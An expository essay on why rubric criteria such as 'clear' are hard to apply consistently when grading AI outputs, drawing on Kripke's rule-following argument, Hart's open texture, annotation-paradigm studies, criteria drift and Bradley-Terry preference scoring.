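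One rater passes the answer because nobody could miss the advice to avoid ibuprofen, while another fails it because many people don't know that "GI" stands for "gastrointestinal". Both have read the answer carefully and can cite the criterion in their favour. Testing patients' comprehension would help, but raters seldom have results from such a test, so they have to decide from the wording.

### Making "clear" clearer

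The rubric could define "clear" as "the reader can tell what to do and why". An answer can then pass even if its prose is stiff and dull, but an easy-to-follow explanation of how warfarin works fails if it never says whether to take the ibuprofen. The two raters still disagree, because a patient who reads "GI bleed" learns that the danger is some kind of bleeding but not where it happens, and the definition doesn't settle whether that is enough to "tell why".

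A reading level looks more exact. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which is widely used in the United States, estimates the school grade a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

If a rubric sets a maximum of grade 8 on a readability formula, raters no longer have to argue about long sentences full of Latin terms. But the formula puts "This may raise your odds of a GI bleed" at grade 1, because it has nine words and only ten syllables. "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause dangerous internal bleeding" also has nine words, but its 20 syllables put it at grade 14, which is university level. Most adults would probably find the second sentence easier to understand. The rubric's author can still let the formula decide, but the criterion then measures only the length of words and sentences. If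 the formula is only a guide, raters must judge when to override it.

Examples also help raters apply a criterion, but raters can't always work out from them which resemblances matter. Suppose the rubric lists "blood thinner" as clear and "anticoagulant" as unclear. Raters will then know to count "high blood pressure" as clear and "hypertension" as unclear. "Anticoagulation clinic" looks like the unclear example, yet a patient on warfarin may well have those words on an appointment card. "GI bleed" resembles "blood thinner" because it contains an everyday word, and "anticoagulant" because it contains a term lay readers may not know.

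The author could also add a rule that any unexplained abbreviation makes an answer unclear. Both raters would then fail the answer about the GI bleed, but they would also have to fail one that recommends "500 mg" of paracetamol, although the abbreviation is printed on the packet. An exception for abbreviations in everyday use would allow "mg", but raters would then need to know whose everyday use counts.

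Each of these additions leaves fewer answers to argue about, but none guarantees that the next answer will be easy to grade. Authors often make them halfway through grading, when a difficult answer turns up.

### Why more instructions may not be enough

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that adding detail to a rule does not fully remove the difficulty of applying it. The course notes *Ludwig Wittgenstein Investigations* illustrate this with the series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. A pupil may suddenly see that these are the squares of the whole numbers and feel able to go on. But to apply the rule "write down the squares", the pupil needs to know what squaring is, and that seems to require another rule. If every rule needs a further rule for its application, no one can begin to apply any rule. Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox as "every course of action can be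 made out to accord with the rule".

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke developed these remarks into an argument that there may be no facts about what anyone means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reconstructs it with a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. The person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the person has always used "plus" for a different function, quaddition, which gives the same results as addition for small numbers and 5 for everything else. If so, the answer should have been 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 correct.

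The sceptic accepts the person's memory, and even allows them complete knowledge of their own mind and past behaviour. Citing a rule learned at school, such as "count out both heaps together", doesn't help, because the sceptic can give "count" a deviant meaning too.

The same argument applies to criterion (c). The sceptic can define an answer as "quear" if someone graded it before today and it is clear, or if no one graded it before today and it contains no commas. Every correct verdict that raters have given so far fits "quear" as well as "clear". Adding the definition or the examples to the rubric doesn't exclude "quear", because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the definition and the way in which new cases should resemble the examples.

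Kripke concedes that the sceptic's proposal is "absolutely wild", but the difficulty is to identify the fact that makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he doesn't endorse the argument but presents it as a problem that Wittgenstein's text raised for him.

Kripke's sceptical argument applies to all language. People have applied "word" to only a finite number of texts, so the argument casts as much doubt on the meaning of "at most 150 words" as on the meaning of "clear". It therefore gives no reason to think that clarity depends on raters any more than length does. It also can't support the view that quality is whatever raters say, because if no words have a definite meaning, the words used to state that view don't either.

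### Why raters' dispositions do not supply the answer

Kripke raises three objections to the view that a person means addition because they are disposed to give sums. Applied to rating, this view holds that raters mean "clear" and not "quear" because they would fail tomorrow's jargon-filled answer even if it had no commas. The correct verdict on a new answer would then be the one that raters are disposed to give.

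The objection from finitude is that some numbers are so large that a person would die before taking them in, so the person has no disposition to answer when asked to add them. Their dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a function that differs from it only for those numbers. This is less of a problem for short texts. A 10,000-word vocabulary allows $10^{600}$ possible sequences of 150 words, but a rater could read any one of them in a minute and would presumably give some verdict. The objection still applies to outputs too long for anyone to read through, such as a program with tens of millions of lines.

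The objection from error matters more for rubrics. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry when adding, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake. But if Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means by "plus", then Smith means a function for which 28 is the right result, and has made no mistake. Similarly, suppose a panel of physicians use "GI" every day and have forgotten that their patients don't. They are all disposed to pass the answer about the GI bleed. If their dispositions define "clear to a reader without medical training", the answer meets the criterion even though it puzzles patients.

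Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will do, while meaning concerns what they should do. Someone who means addition should answer 125, even if tiredness makes them say 115. If a patient complains that an answer marked "clear" was baffling, pointing out that raters tend to pass such answers doesn't justify the mark. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning carries such obligations, but the objections from finitude and error don't depend on this claim.

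Kripke's objection applies to the idea that raters' own inclinations to say "clear" determine what they mean by the word. It does not refute the view that clarity is a text's disposition to produce understanding in lay readers, since on that view the physicians are wrong about what their patients would understand.

### Replies to Kripke

Kripke replies on Wittgenstein's behalf by appealing to the community. On this account, no fact about Jones alone makes it true that he means addition by "plus". But other people may say that he does if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his mistakes look like ordinary miscalculations. This practice is useful because it helps people tell which grocers they can trust to count out five apples.

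Rating projects do something similar when they give new raters a practice batch and keep those who mostly agree with experienced colleagues. This identifies a rater who thinks "clear" refers to comma use, but not a misconception that the whole panel shares. Kripke denies that the correct sum is by definition whatever the community would say. His account is about when people may treat someone as a competent speaker, so it doesn't imply that the majority's verdict is right.

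Critics argue that the reply also undermines itself. If there are no facts about whether anyone follows a rule, there is also no fact about whether a community follows its own rule for deciding who means addition. Anyone who tests new raters must likewise assume that "agrees with experienced raters" has a definite meaning.

Other philosophers keep dispositions but idealise them. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though no one could get it there, and suggests that people may likewise have dispositions for sums beyond their reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. A person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but no one would conclude from this that the person has the potential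 to become world champion.

Jared Warren's 2020 version is meant to answer the objection from error. Jones means addition if she is stably disposed, in normal situations, to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. Situations are normal when nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of other answers tends towards zero as she does more sums. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a clear-headed Jones might still mean some other function and be giving the wrong answers for it. It is hard to see how to rule that out without adding that she means addition, which the account was supposed to explain.

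For rubrics, Warren's conditions suggest giving raters rest and time and asking them to rate each answer more than once. These precautions help prevent slips, but the physicians who overlook "GI" aren't tired and would pass the answer every time. One could also require raters to know which terms patients understand. This isn't circular, because someone can find that out without asking the raters. But it corrects the physicians by reference to patients, so the raters' dispositions no longer set the standard.

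John McDowell and Barry Stroud reject the assumption, behind Kripke's paradox, that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. If every rule needed an interpretation, each interpretation would need another, and the regress would be unavoidable. But a trained person who hears "add 2" after 10 just writes 12. Alexander Miller, who defends a view of this sort, says that training in a practice enables people to apply a rule with no intermediate step. Boghossian and Wright doubt that such a person is following a rule at all. They think of rule-following as inferring what to do from the rule and the circumstances, and Boghossian adds that inference is itself rule-following, so the regress starts again. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, treats these as new puzzles, distinct from Kripke's.

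If McDowell and Stroud are right, a rubric doesn't need to contain instructions for its own use. A short criterion can be definite for people who share the relevant training, and a long one may mean little to someone without it. The standard can still be independent of any particular rater's verdict, since a trained person can misapply a rule. But a rubric always needs trained readers, and what training would put a model judge in their position is an open question.

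The reply also doesn't help much with the original dispute, because two trained raters may each feel that they simply see whether the answer is clear and still give opposite verdicts.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

David Lewis proposed in 1983 that some candidate meanings are more eligible than others. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" because it requires doing one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. "Quear" has the same defect. But suppose one rater takes "clear" to mean that the reader gets the main message, and another takes it to mean that the reader understands every term. Neither reading has that defect, so Lewis's test gives no reason to prefer either. Disputes between real raters are usually of this kind, and refuting Kripke's sceptic would not settle them.

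The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described such disputes in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether bicycles, roller skates and electric toy cars count. Hart called this feature of general rules their "open texture", a term he borrowed from Friedrich Waismann. He explained that people who make rules can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided how to balance their aims in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have considered how much quiet they would give up to let a child play with a toy car. Further rules about interpretation can reduce the doubt but not remove it, because they also use general words.

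Hart's claim is much milder than the sceptic's, since he thinks most cases are plain. An answer to the patient that consists only of "concomitant NSAID use potentiates haemorrhagic risk" is not clear to lay readers, and a rater who passes it has made a mistake. Whoever wrote criterion (c) probably had answers like that in mind. They may not have considered a short, direct answer with one unfamiliar abbreviation, or decided whether its brevity makes up for the abbreviation. Hart would say that someone has to choose whether such an answer counts as clear.

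Hart calls a game "scorer's discretion" when the score is whatever the scorer says. He contrasts this with ordinary games, in which the scorer's ruling is final but can still be wrong under the scoring rule. Similarly, a rater's verdict can be final in a dataset and still misapply the criterion, at least in plain cases.

People can disagree about whether a ruling on a doubtful case states what the criterion already required or makes a new decision. Suppose the rubric's author announces that "GI bleed" is unclear. Raters who passed the answer last week were wrong if the criterion had required this all along, but not if the ruling is a new decision. George Wilson, one of Kripke's commentators, suggests that the meaning of an expression gets settled only over time, which fits better with the ruling being a new decision. Miller objects that this view is open to the same sceptical challenge it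 is meant to avoid. Either way, the author may need to have last week's answers graded again so that the scores are comparable.

### Asking for raters' views or giving them a policy

Projects differ in whether they leave doubtful cases to raters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to give their own views, so that the labels form a detailed survey of opinion. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply one view, stated in the project's guidelines. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs the descriptive approach, while a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs the prescriptive one.

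In an experiment that predates most current work with model judges, 60 annotators were randomly divided into three groups of 20. Each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and only their instructions differed.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
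| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa discounts the agreement that would arise by chance. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

People who write rubrics can learn the most from the control group, whose members had a definition and a question that told them to apply criteria, yet agreed no more than people who gave their personal opinions. They also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. Hate speech and clarity are different subjects, but the result gives reason to doubt that a one-line definition of clarity, such as "the reader can tell what to do and why", would make raters agree much more.

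Detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal but didn't make it complete. Röttger and colleagues think gaps in guidelines are inevitable, so annotators will sometimes have to use personal judgment. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. High agreement also doesn't show that the guidelines describe hate speech correctly. Another company could write equally detailed guidelines that drew the boundary elsewhere, and its annotators might agree just as often on different labels. Röttger and colleagues would not regard this as a flaw, because they hold that there is no single objective truth about which posts are hateful.

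For criterion (c), the approach depends on who the raters are. It is reasonable to ask patients "Do you personally find this answer clear?", but not physicians, because the criterion is not about how clear the answer is to them. Physicians need either guidelines or evidence about lay readers.

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) connects the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive approaches to how tightly a project should define its subject. The paper suggests that a descriptive project may do better with a loose definition that uses only some of the available criteria, and it recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation.

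*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators in prescriptive projects usually record a label but not the guideline they relied on, so no one can later tell how the guidelines led to the labels. The paper proposes recording both for every item. It found only one earlier project that did something similar, in which annotators who labelled antisemitic posts had to specify the guideline that applied.

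Such records would help with the ibuprofen answer. Suppose two raters both fail it, one because of "GI bleed" and the other because of "anticoagulation clinic". An agreement statistic counts this as full agreement, even though the raters applied the criterion differently and may well disagree on the next answer. If they had to name the guideline behind each verdict, the rubric's author could see which parts of it they were using and which answers no guideline covered.

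### Agreement by convention

Projects can also produce agreement by setting a rule for doubtful cases. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a recent example, tests which of two conflicting values an AI agent favours when it carries out a task with software tools. A model drafts a rubric for each task, and psychologists proofread it and rewrite unsound items. Each item describes the behaviour that earns 2 points, 1 point or none, and a model judge applies the items to the record of everything the agent did.

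To check the judge, three psychologists scored 100 of these records with the same rubrics, without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model had produced each record. Their instructions were to "assign the lower defensible score under ambiguity". The human scores matched the judge's exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. The average difference was 0.09 points, so nearly all the mismatches were by a single point.

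Suppose two raters apply criterion (c) to 100 answers, of which 70 are plainly clear, ten are plainly unclear and 20 are doubtful. If each rater decides the doubtful answers by coin toss, they will agree on about ten of those and about 90 answers in all. If both follow a convention of failing every doubtful answer, they will agree on all 100, and 70 will pass. If the convention is to pass every doubtful answer, they will again agree on all 100, but 90 will pass. Raters can therefore agree perfectly under the same written criterion and still produce very different scores depending on the convention, and neither convention makes "clear" more precise.

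The calculation assumes that the raters recognise the same answers as doubtful, which they may not. A physician who has never wondered about "GI" will see no ambiguity and pass the answer without thinking of the convention. Raters must also judge which scores are "defensible", so an instruction for resolving doubt can itself be unclear in some cases. For example, the psychologists' scoring sheet also used a score of 1 for "ambiguous evidence". If it is unclear whether an agent's behaviour supports a value partly or not at all, that description points to 1, but the rule about the lower defensible score points to 0. A psychologist had to decide which instruction took priority.

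The 91.8% is good evidence that a model judge can closely reproduce psychologists' scores on these rubrics, but much weaker evidence that the wording alone determines the scores. The psychologists had completed a practice batch first, and their colleagues had already repaired or rewritten 373 of the 4,335 rubrics. Dong and colleagues didn't run a comparison without the rule about ambiguity, so its contribution is unknown. They also don't report item-by-item agreement among the psychologists. When they ran the judge five times on the same records with the same rubrics, it gave an item the same score every time in 94.8% of cases. Some of the remaining variation therefore doesn't come from raters understanding the words differently.

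The mismatches may reveal more about the convention than the matches do. In the most common one, the human score was 1 and the model's was 2. Dong and colleagues conclude that the judge sometimes gives too much credit for partly satisfied items. But the prompt they print for the judge omits the instruction to choose the lower defensible score. On an item where 1 and 2 were both defensible, a psychologist who followed the instructions had to give 1, while the judge could give 2. Adding the missing sentence to the judge's prompt and scoring the same records again would help separate the two explanations. If most of the gap closed, the difference probably came from the instructions rather than from how the judge applied the items.

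## Why criteria change while answers are being graded

The psychologists who scored Agent-ValueBench used rubrics that their colleagues had already repaired. But developers who test their own systems tend to rewrite their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners do this and named the result "criteria drift", meaning that people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes those criteria.

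The nine participants, who all had experience building software on language models, used a tool called EvalGen. In EvalGen, a language model proposes criteria and the user edits them. The tool then generates several checks for each criterion, either short programs or prompts for a model judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs thumbs up or thumbs down, and for each criterion the tool keeps the check that best matches those grades. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

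They worked with 100 tweets and the outputs that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had produced from them. The prompt was to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet and describe each in a sentence, choosing only entities found in a knowledge base like Wikipedia and not extracting hashtags. One participant changed the task to sentiment analysis. Seven participants began with criteria, mostly the tool's suggestions, while two graded five to ten outputs first.

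Shankar and colleagues observed two kinds of criteria drift, both in the same five participants. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had a criterion that the extracted entities be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an entity that wasn't one, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

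The ban on hashtags left unclear whether a name was acceptable without the "#" symbol. Some outputs repeated a hashtag such as "#justdoit", while others gave "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". One participant began to wonder whether outputs of the second kind were acceptable, and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". Two others disagreed. One didn't want Nike extracted at all, and the other wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the "#" character, which matched only the second participant's grades.

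Several participants went back to change earlier grades, but one tried to stay consistent with theirs instead. This person was one of the two who wanted to relax the rule about proper nouns, and twice reported giving a thumbs down to an output they didn't think was bad. Their grades would make the criterion look stable, although their view had changed.

### Does drift have to happen?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to completely determine" evaluation criteria before people judge outputs. They doubt that the criteria would have settled with another hour or two of grading, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour and new behaviour would call for new adaptations. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep arriving and the criteria never fully settle.

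A study of nine people on one task can show that drift happens, even among experienced developers, but not that it must. If "completely" means that the criteria settle every possible output, the claim is probably true, but for the reason Hart gave about vehicles in the park. Grading outputs doesn't remove that problem, since someone who has graded 100 may still be unsure about the next one. If "completely" means "well enough to grade by", the study doesn't test the claim, because nobody tried to write the best criteria they could before seeing any outputs.

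Someone could have noticed the hashtag problem without seeing any outputs. The tweets already contained "#Nike", and a careful reader of 20 tweets might well have asked what to do about it. A comparison group that only read the tweets and thought for ten minutes would have shown how much seeing the outputs contributed. The proper-noun case did require outputs, because reading the tweets couldn't show how often the model would break the rule.

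### Discovered, constructed or lowered

People might change a criterion during grading because they realize they worded an existing standard badly. They might also have had no standard and formed one from the outputs they saw, or had one and lowered it because the outputs kept falling short. These explanations are hard to tell apart by watching a single session, but they predict different results later.

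| Explanation | Regrading the same outputs | Grading fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Raters correct verdicts that the old wording got wrong, in both directions, and the new verdicts last | The revised criterion needs few further changes, whichever outputs the raters saw first |
| Construction | Verdicts may move again when something else catches the raters' attention | Raters who began with different outputs apply different criteria |
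| Lowering | Most changes turn a fail into a pass, especially for common faults | Raters who began with poor outputs pass more, and may become stricter again after seeing better ones |

Lowering seems the most likely explanation for the change from "all" to "most". "Most" looks like a concession to what the model could manage, and Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour better. The change could instead be a discovery. The prompt asked for entities, and "climate change" has an encyclopedia entry although it is not a proper noun, so a rater might realise that "proper noun" was a poor substitute for what they cared about. But then the natural correction would be to ask whether each entity has an entry, and an output with no proper nouns could pass. Lowering would be a more convincing explanation if the two participants had later graded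 a better model's outputs and become stricter again.

Using outputs to set a threshold doesn't always lower a standard. Another participant proposed looking at the spread of word counts to see whether answers of unusual length had other faults, such as rambling. A limit chosen this way could be stricter than the participant's first guess.

### Criteria written before and after seeing answers

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the two stages that EvalGen combines. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant worked through three scenarios in one field, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease or feedback on a pupil's algebra. Participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone,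 then about 15 minutes reading three model outputs and refining their criteria or adding new ones. Five language models performed the same two steps.

The experts wrote detailed criteria before seeing any outputs. One dietitian required recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. This counts against the stronger reading of the claim that criteria cannot be determined before grading, since a specialist can determine many of them in ten minutes from the prompt alone.

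Reading the outputs still changed the criteria people wrote. Before seeing them, the dietitians had no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. The three groups also converged on features that the outputs happened to have. After reading an output that opened with the statement that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal.

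The models' new criteria mostly described what was already in the outputs, whereas people also wrote criteria in response to errors and omissions. Sometimes the models' criteria conflicted with people's. For example, one model's criterion required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term.

Szymanski and colleagues ask, but do not settle, whether they were seeing real drift or something like overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Their examples suggest that both occur. After an output recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion forbidding them. Dietitians had already listed diets to avoid before reading any outputs, so this addition probably extended a standard they held. A new requirement for a bulleted list of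 foods under each recommendation is more likely to be overfitting, because a well-written paragraph might serve the patient equally well.

The design also makes drift hard to measure. The researchers asked everyone to refine or add criteria in the second stage, so participants may have added some only because they thought they should. No group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing outputs, and nobody applied the two sets of criteria to new answers.

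### How much verdicts change anyway

A rater who gives an answer a different grade a week later hasn't necessarily changed criteria. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of answers, then repeated the task three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Nobody had given them a new criterion, so if a third of preferences change in a study of drift, that might be nothing unusual. Judgments are steadier on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged the similarity of two answers again after a long delay, with the order reversed, and their scores moved by an average of 0.33 points or less on a five-point scale.

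The direction of label changes helps to separate drift from noise. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical antithesis in research papers, gave two annotators hidden repeats of items they had already labelled. One kept 61 of 80 labels and changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. The other kept 67 of 80, but the share of recent items this annotator found annoying rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. That could be drift, even though this annotator was more consistent on the repeats.

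Fatigue can also produce a trend, so a rater whose standards seem to relax late in the day may just have stopped reading carefully. The three annotators in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average at the start, and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the last batches. For two of them, long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply.

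*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of repeated labelling, although it examines social influence in AI-written dialogues, not the quality of answers. Its 25 annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each labelled 30 dialogues with any of 20 techniques of influence, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65% of their labels for each technique. They kept "flattery" 74.5% of the time but "liking" only 40.8%, often replacing "liking" with "labeling". The total number of labels hardly changed.

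Such one-way substitutions are unlikely to be pure noise. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators were becoming more competent, which would support the view that they were discovering the same correct labels. If they were, their agreement with each other should have risen clearly, but it went from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the difference was not statistically significant.

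Models trained on the second set of labels were slightly better at predicting labels from the main round, which is further evidence of competence. However, the annotators labeled both the second set and the main round after a calibration session that followed their first 30 dialogues. The labels may resemble each other because of that session, whether or not they are more accurate.

### Preferences made on the spot

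The idea that raters construct their standards has a long history in psychology. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's verdicts. The paper draws on Paul Slovic's 1995 work, which argued that people often have no complete ranking and, when asked for a preference, build one from whatever considerations seem relevant. As a result, a person may choose A over B yet score B higher when rating each on a numerical scale.

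Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of model answers. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical material scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which the rater noticed that day. Another person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange of greetings. The researchers infer that this person had no preference to measure.

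The paper classifies 14 of the 44 cases as constructed preferences and 25 as lacking any preference. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency and classified them partly by judging whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. The Kanye example still shows how a criterion can shift without anyone rewording it, since "handles the question well" meant balance on one occasion and perhaps candour on the other.

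If raters construct their preferences for criterion (d) as they grade, there may have been no earlier standard that their first verdicts failed to meet. They could still make other mistakes, such as preferring the warm reply about ibuprofen because they wrongly believe it is safe.

### Principles and verdicts that correct each other

Philosophers have long defended something similar to changing a criterion to fit a verdict, though doing so can look like cheating. John Rawls described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as "reflective equilibrium". A person starts with considered judgments about particular cases, made calmly and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either. They continue until the principles and judgments fit, and a new case can start the process again.

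On this view, neither the rubric nor the rater's reaction automatically takes priority. A dietitian who likes an answer but notices that it breaks a rule about added sugar may decide that the friendly tone was misleading. But if the answer is advice for someone whose blood sugar is dangerously low, the dietitian should change the rule instead. Each revision needs a reason related to the answer's quality. "The model often does this" and "I failed the last one" are not such reasons, so two of the adjustments in the EvalGen study would need a better defence than the participants gave.

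Richard Brandt, Peter Singer and other critics objected that a person could reach equilibrium just by making their prejudices consistent. Five raters who love long answers could adopt a principle in favour of length and find that it fits all their verdicts. Rawls replied by widening the process so that people also weigh rival principles and the arguments for them. Raters of medical answers should also consider evidence about bleeding and about what patients understand. Rawls did not claim that everyone would reach the same equilibrium, and raters choosing between a blunt answer and a detailed one might not.

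Reflective equilibrium is a method for deciding what to believe. Using it does not commit anyone to the further claim that a verdict is correct because it survives the method.

Revising a criterion after seeing answers does not by itself make it depend on raters' responses. Two people relaxed the rule about proper nouns because of the outputs they saw, but an output with two proper nouns out of three entities meets the relaxed rule whatever they think. It would be a stronger sign of dependence if raters kept changing a criterion to match whatever they liked in each new batch and could give no other reason for the changes.

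### Revise, freeze, regrade, test

Some recent methods build revision in. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool, Attune, that derives criteria from outputs because users discover them there. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) lengthens rubrics during training as new weaknesses appear. This may improve the criteria, but scores from before and after a revision are no longer comparable. The following protocol keeps the benefit of seeing outputs while making it possible to test what they did to the standard:

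1. Revise the criteria on one sample of answers, and record which answer prompted each change and why.
2. Freeze everything that affects a verdict, including examples, rules for doubtful cases and any model judge.
3. Regrade the sample blind, in a new order and with the old grades hidden.
4. Apply the frozen criteria to answers that nobody saw during revision.

Revising criteria requires verdicts from people who know the subject. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a model that freely revised a rubric kept adding requirements, until the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run. Criteria can evidently become too strict as well as too lenient. In a separate attempt to repair a rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports, a model wrote its own test reports and the verdicts they should receive. The judge agreed with at least 71 of the 72 verdicts, but the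 rubric remained as bad as before, and only labels on real reports exposed the fault.

A model judge's scores can change even when its prompt stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one family of models shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. It recommends keeping the model version fixed and regularly rescoring the same set of essays. In that study, a check with 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. Guidelines for human annotators can also change, so they need the same care. The annotators of *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of texts on prion disease, did not label "brain" as an anatomical location at first. They later decided that they should, and applied the final rule throughout.

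Blind regrading removes raters' temptation to repeat their earlier verdicts just to be consistent, but it also needs a control. *RubricCraft* (2026), for example, compares its finished rubrics with simpler ones and grades the same outputs three times. Suppose 20 raters start with a version of criterion (c) that fails any answer with an unexplained medical term. Ten of them, chosen at random, revise it while grading 50 answers from a weak model, and the other ten revise it while grading 50 answers from a strong one. Each group then regrades its own sample, with half its members using the old wording and half the new. If raters change an average of five verdicts each with the old wording and 15 with the new, the revision accounts for about ten changes per rater. If nearly all of those turn a fail into a pass, the group has relaxed its standard, though perhaps for a good reason.

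Both groups then grade the same 100 new answers. If each passes about 70, and mostly the same ones, the sample made little difference, as expected if criteria are discovered. If the weak-model group passes 85 and the other 55, seeing poor answers has probably lowered one group's standard, or seeing good ones has raised the other's. If each passes 70 but only about 50 are the same, which is roughly the overlap expected by chance, the groups have constructed different standards.

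The fresh answers should include kinds that the revision sample lacked. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports natural-looking rubric edits that left a judge's benchmark performance intact but reduced its accuracy in another domain by up to 27.9%. If the raters change the criterion again after this test, the answers they have just seen become part of the revision sample, and the raters need new ones for the next test.

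The groups could still agree because they share a misconception. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) checks refined instructions against held-out human ratings and tests whether several model raters agree more when they use the instructions. Neither check would reveal that the humans had all become too lenient. When the criterion is clarity, a researcher can find out which group was right by testing whether patients understand the disputed answers. No comprehension test can decide between the groups on criterion (d), and the obvious thing to collect is more preferences.

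## What a preference label records

A preference label records that one rater, on one occasion, chose one of two answers. It doesn't record why the rater chose it, how strong the preference was, or whether the rater noticed a particular detail, such as a sentence about bleeding. Developers condense thousands of these labels into a score for each answer, which people can easily mistake for a measurement of quality.

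### From choices to a scale

The usual way to turn raters' choices into scores is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If raters choose answer A over answer B in 75% of comparisons, the odds in favour of A are 3 to 1. The model assumes that odds multiply, so if A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, A is a 6-to-1 favourite over C.

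This assumption is enough to put all the answers on one scale. Pick any answer R as a reference point, and let $u_A$ be the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A over R. If $p$ is the probability that raters choose A over B, the odds of A against B are the odds of A against R multiplied by the odds of R against B:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{u_A} \times e^{-u_B} = e^{u_A - u_B}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Bradley–Terry formula:

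$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

A win rate of 75% therefore corresponds to a difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. An even split corresponds to 0, and a win rate of 95% to about 2.94.

The number $u_A$ summarises how often raters choose A over the reference answer. Only differences between such numbers are meaningful, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every prediction the same. The derivation does not use the quality of the answers, so if three answers all tell the patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen, the one raters choose most often still gets the highest $u$ of the three.

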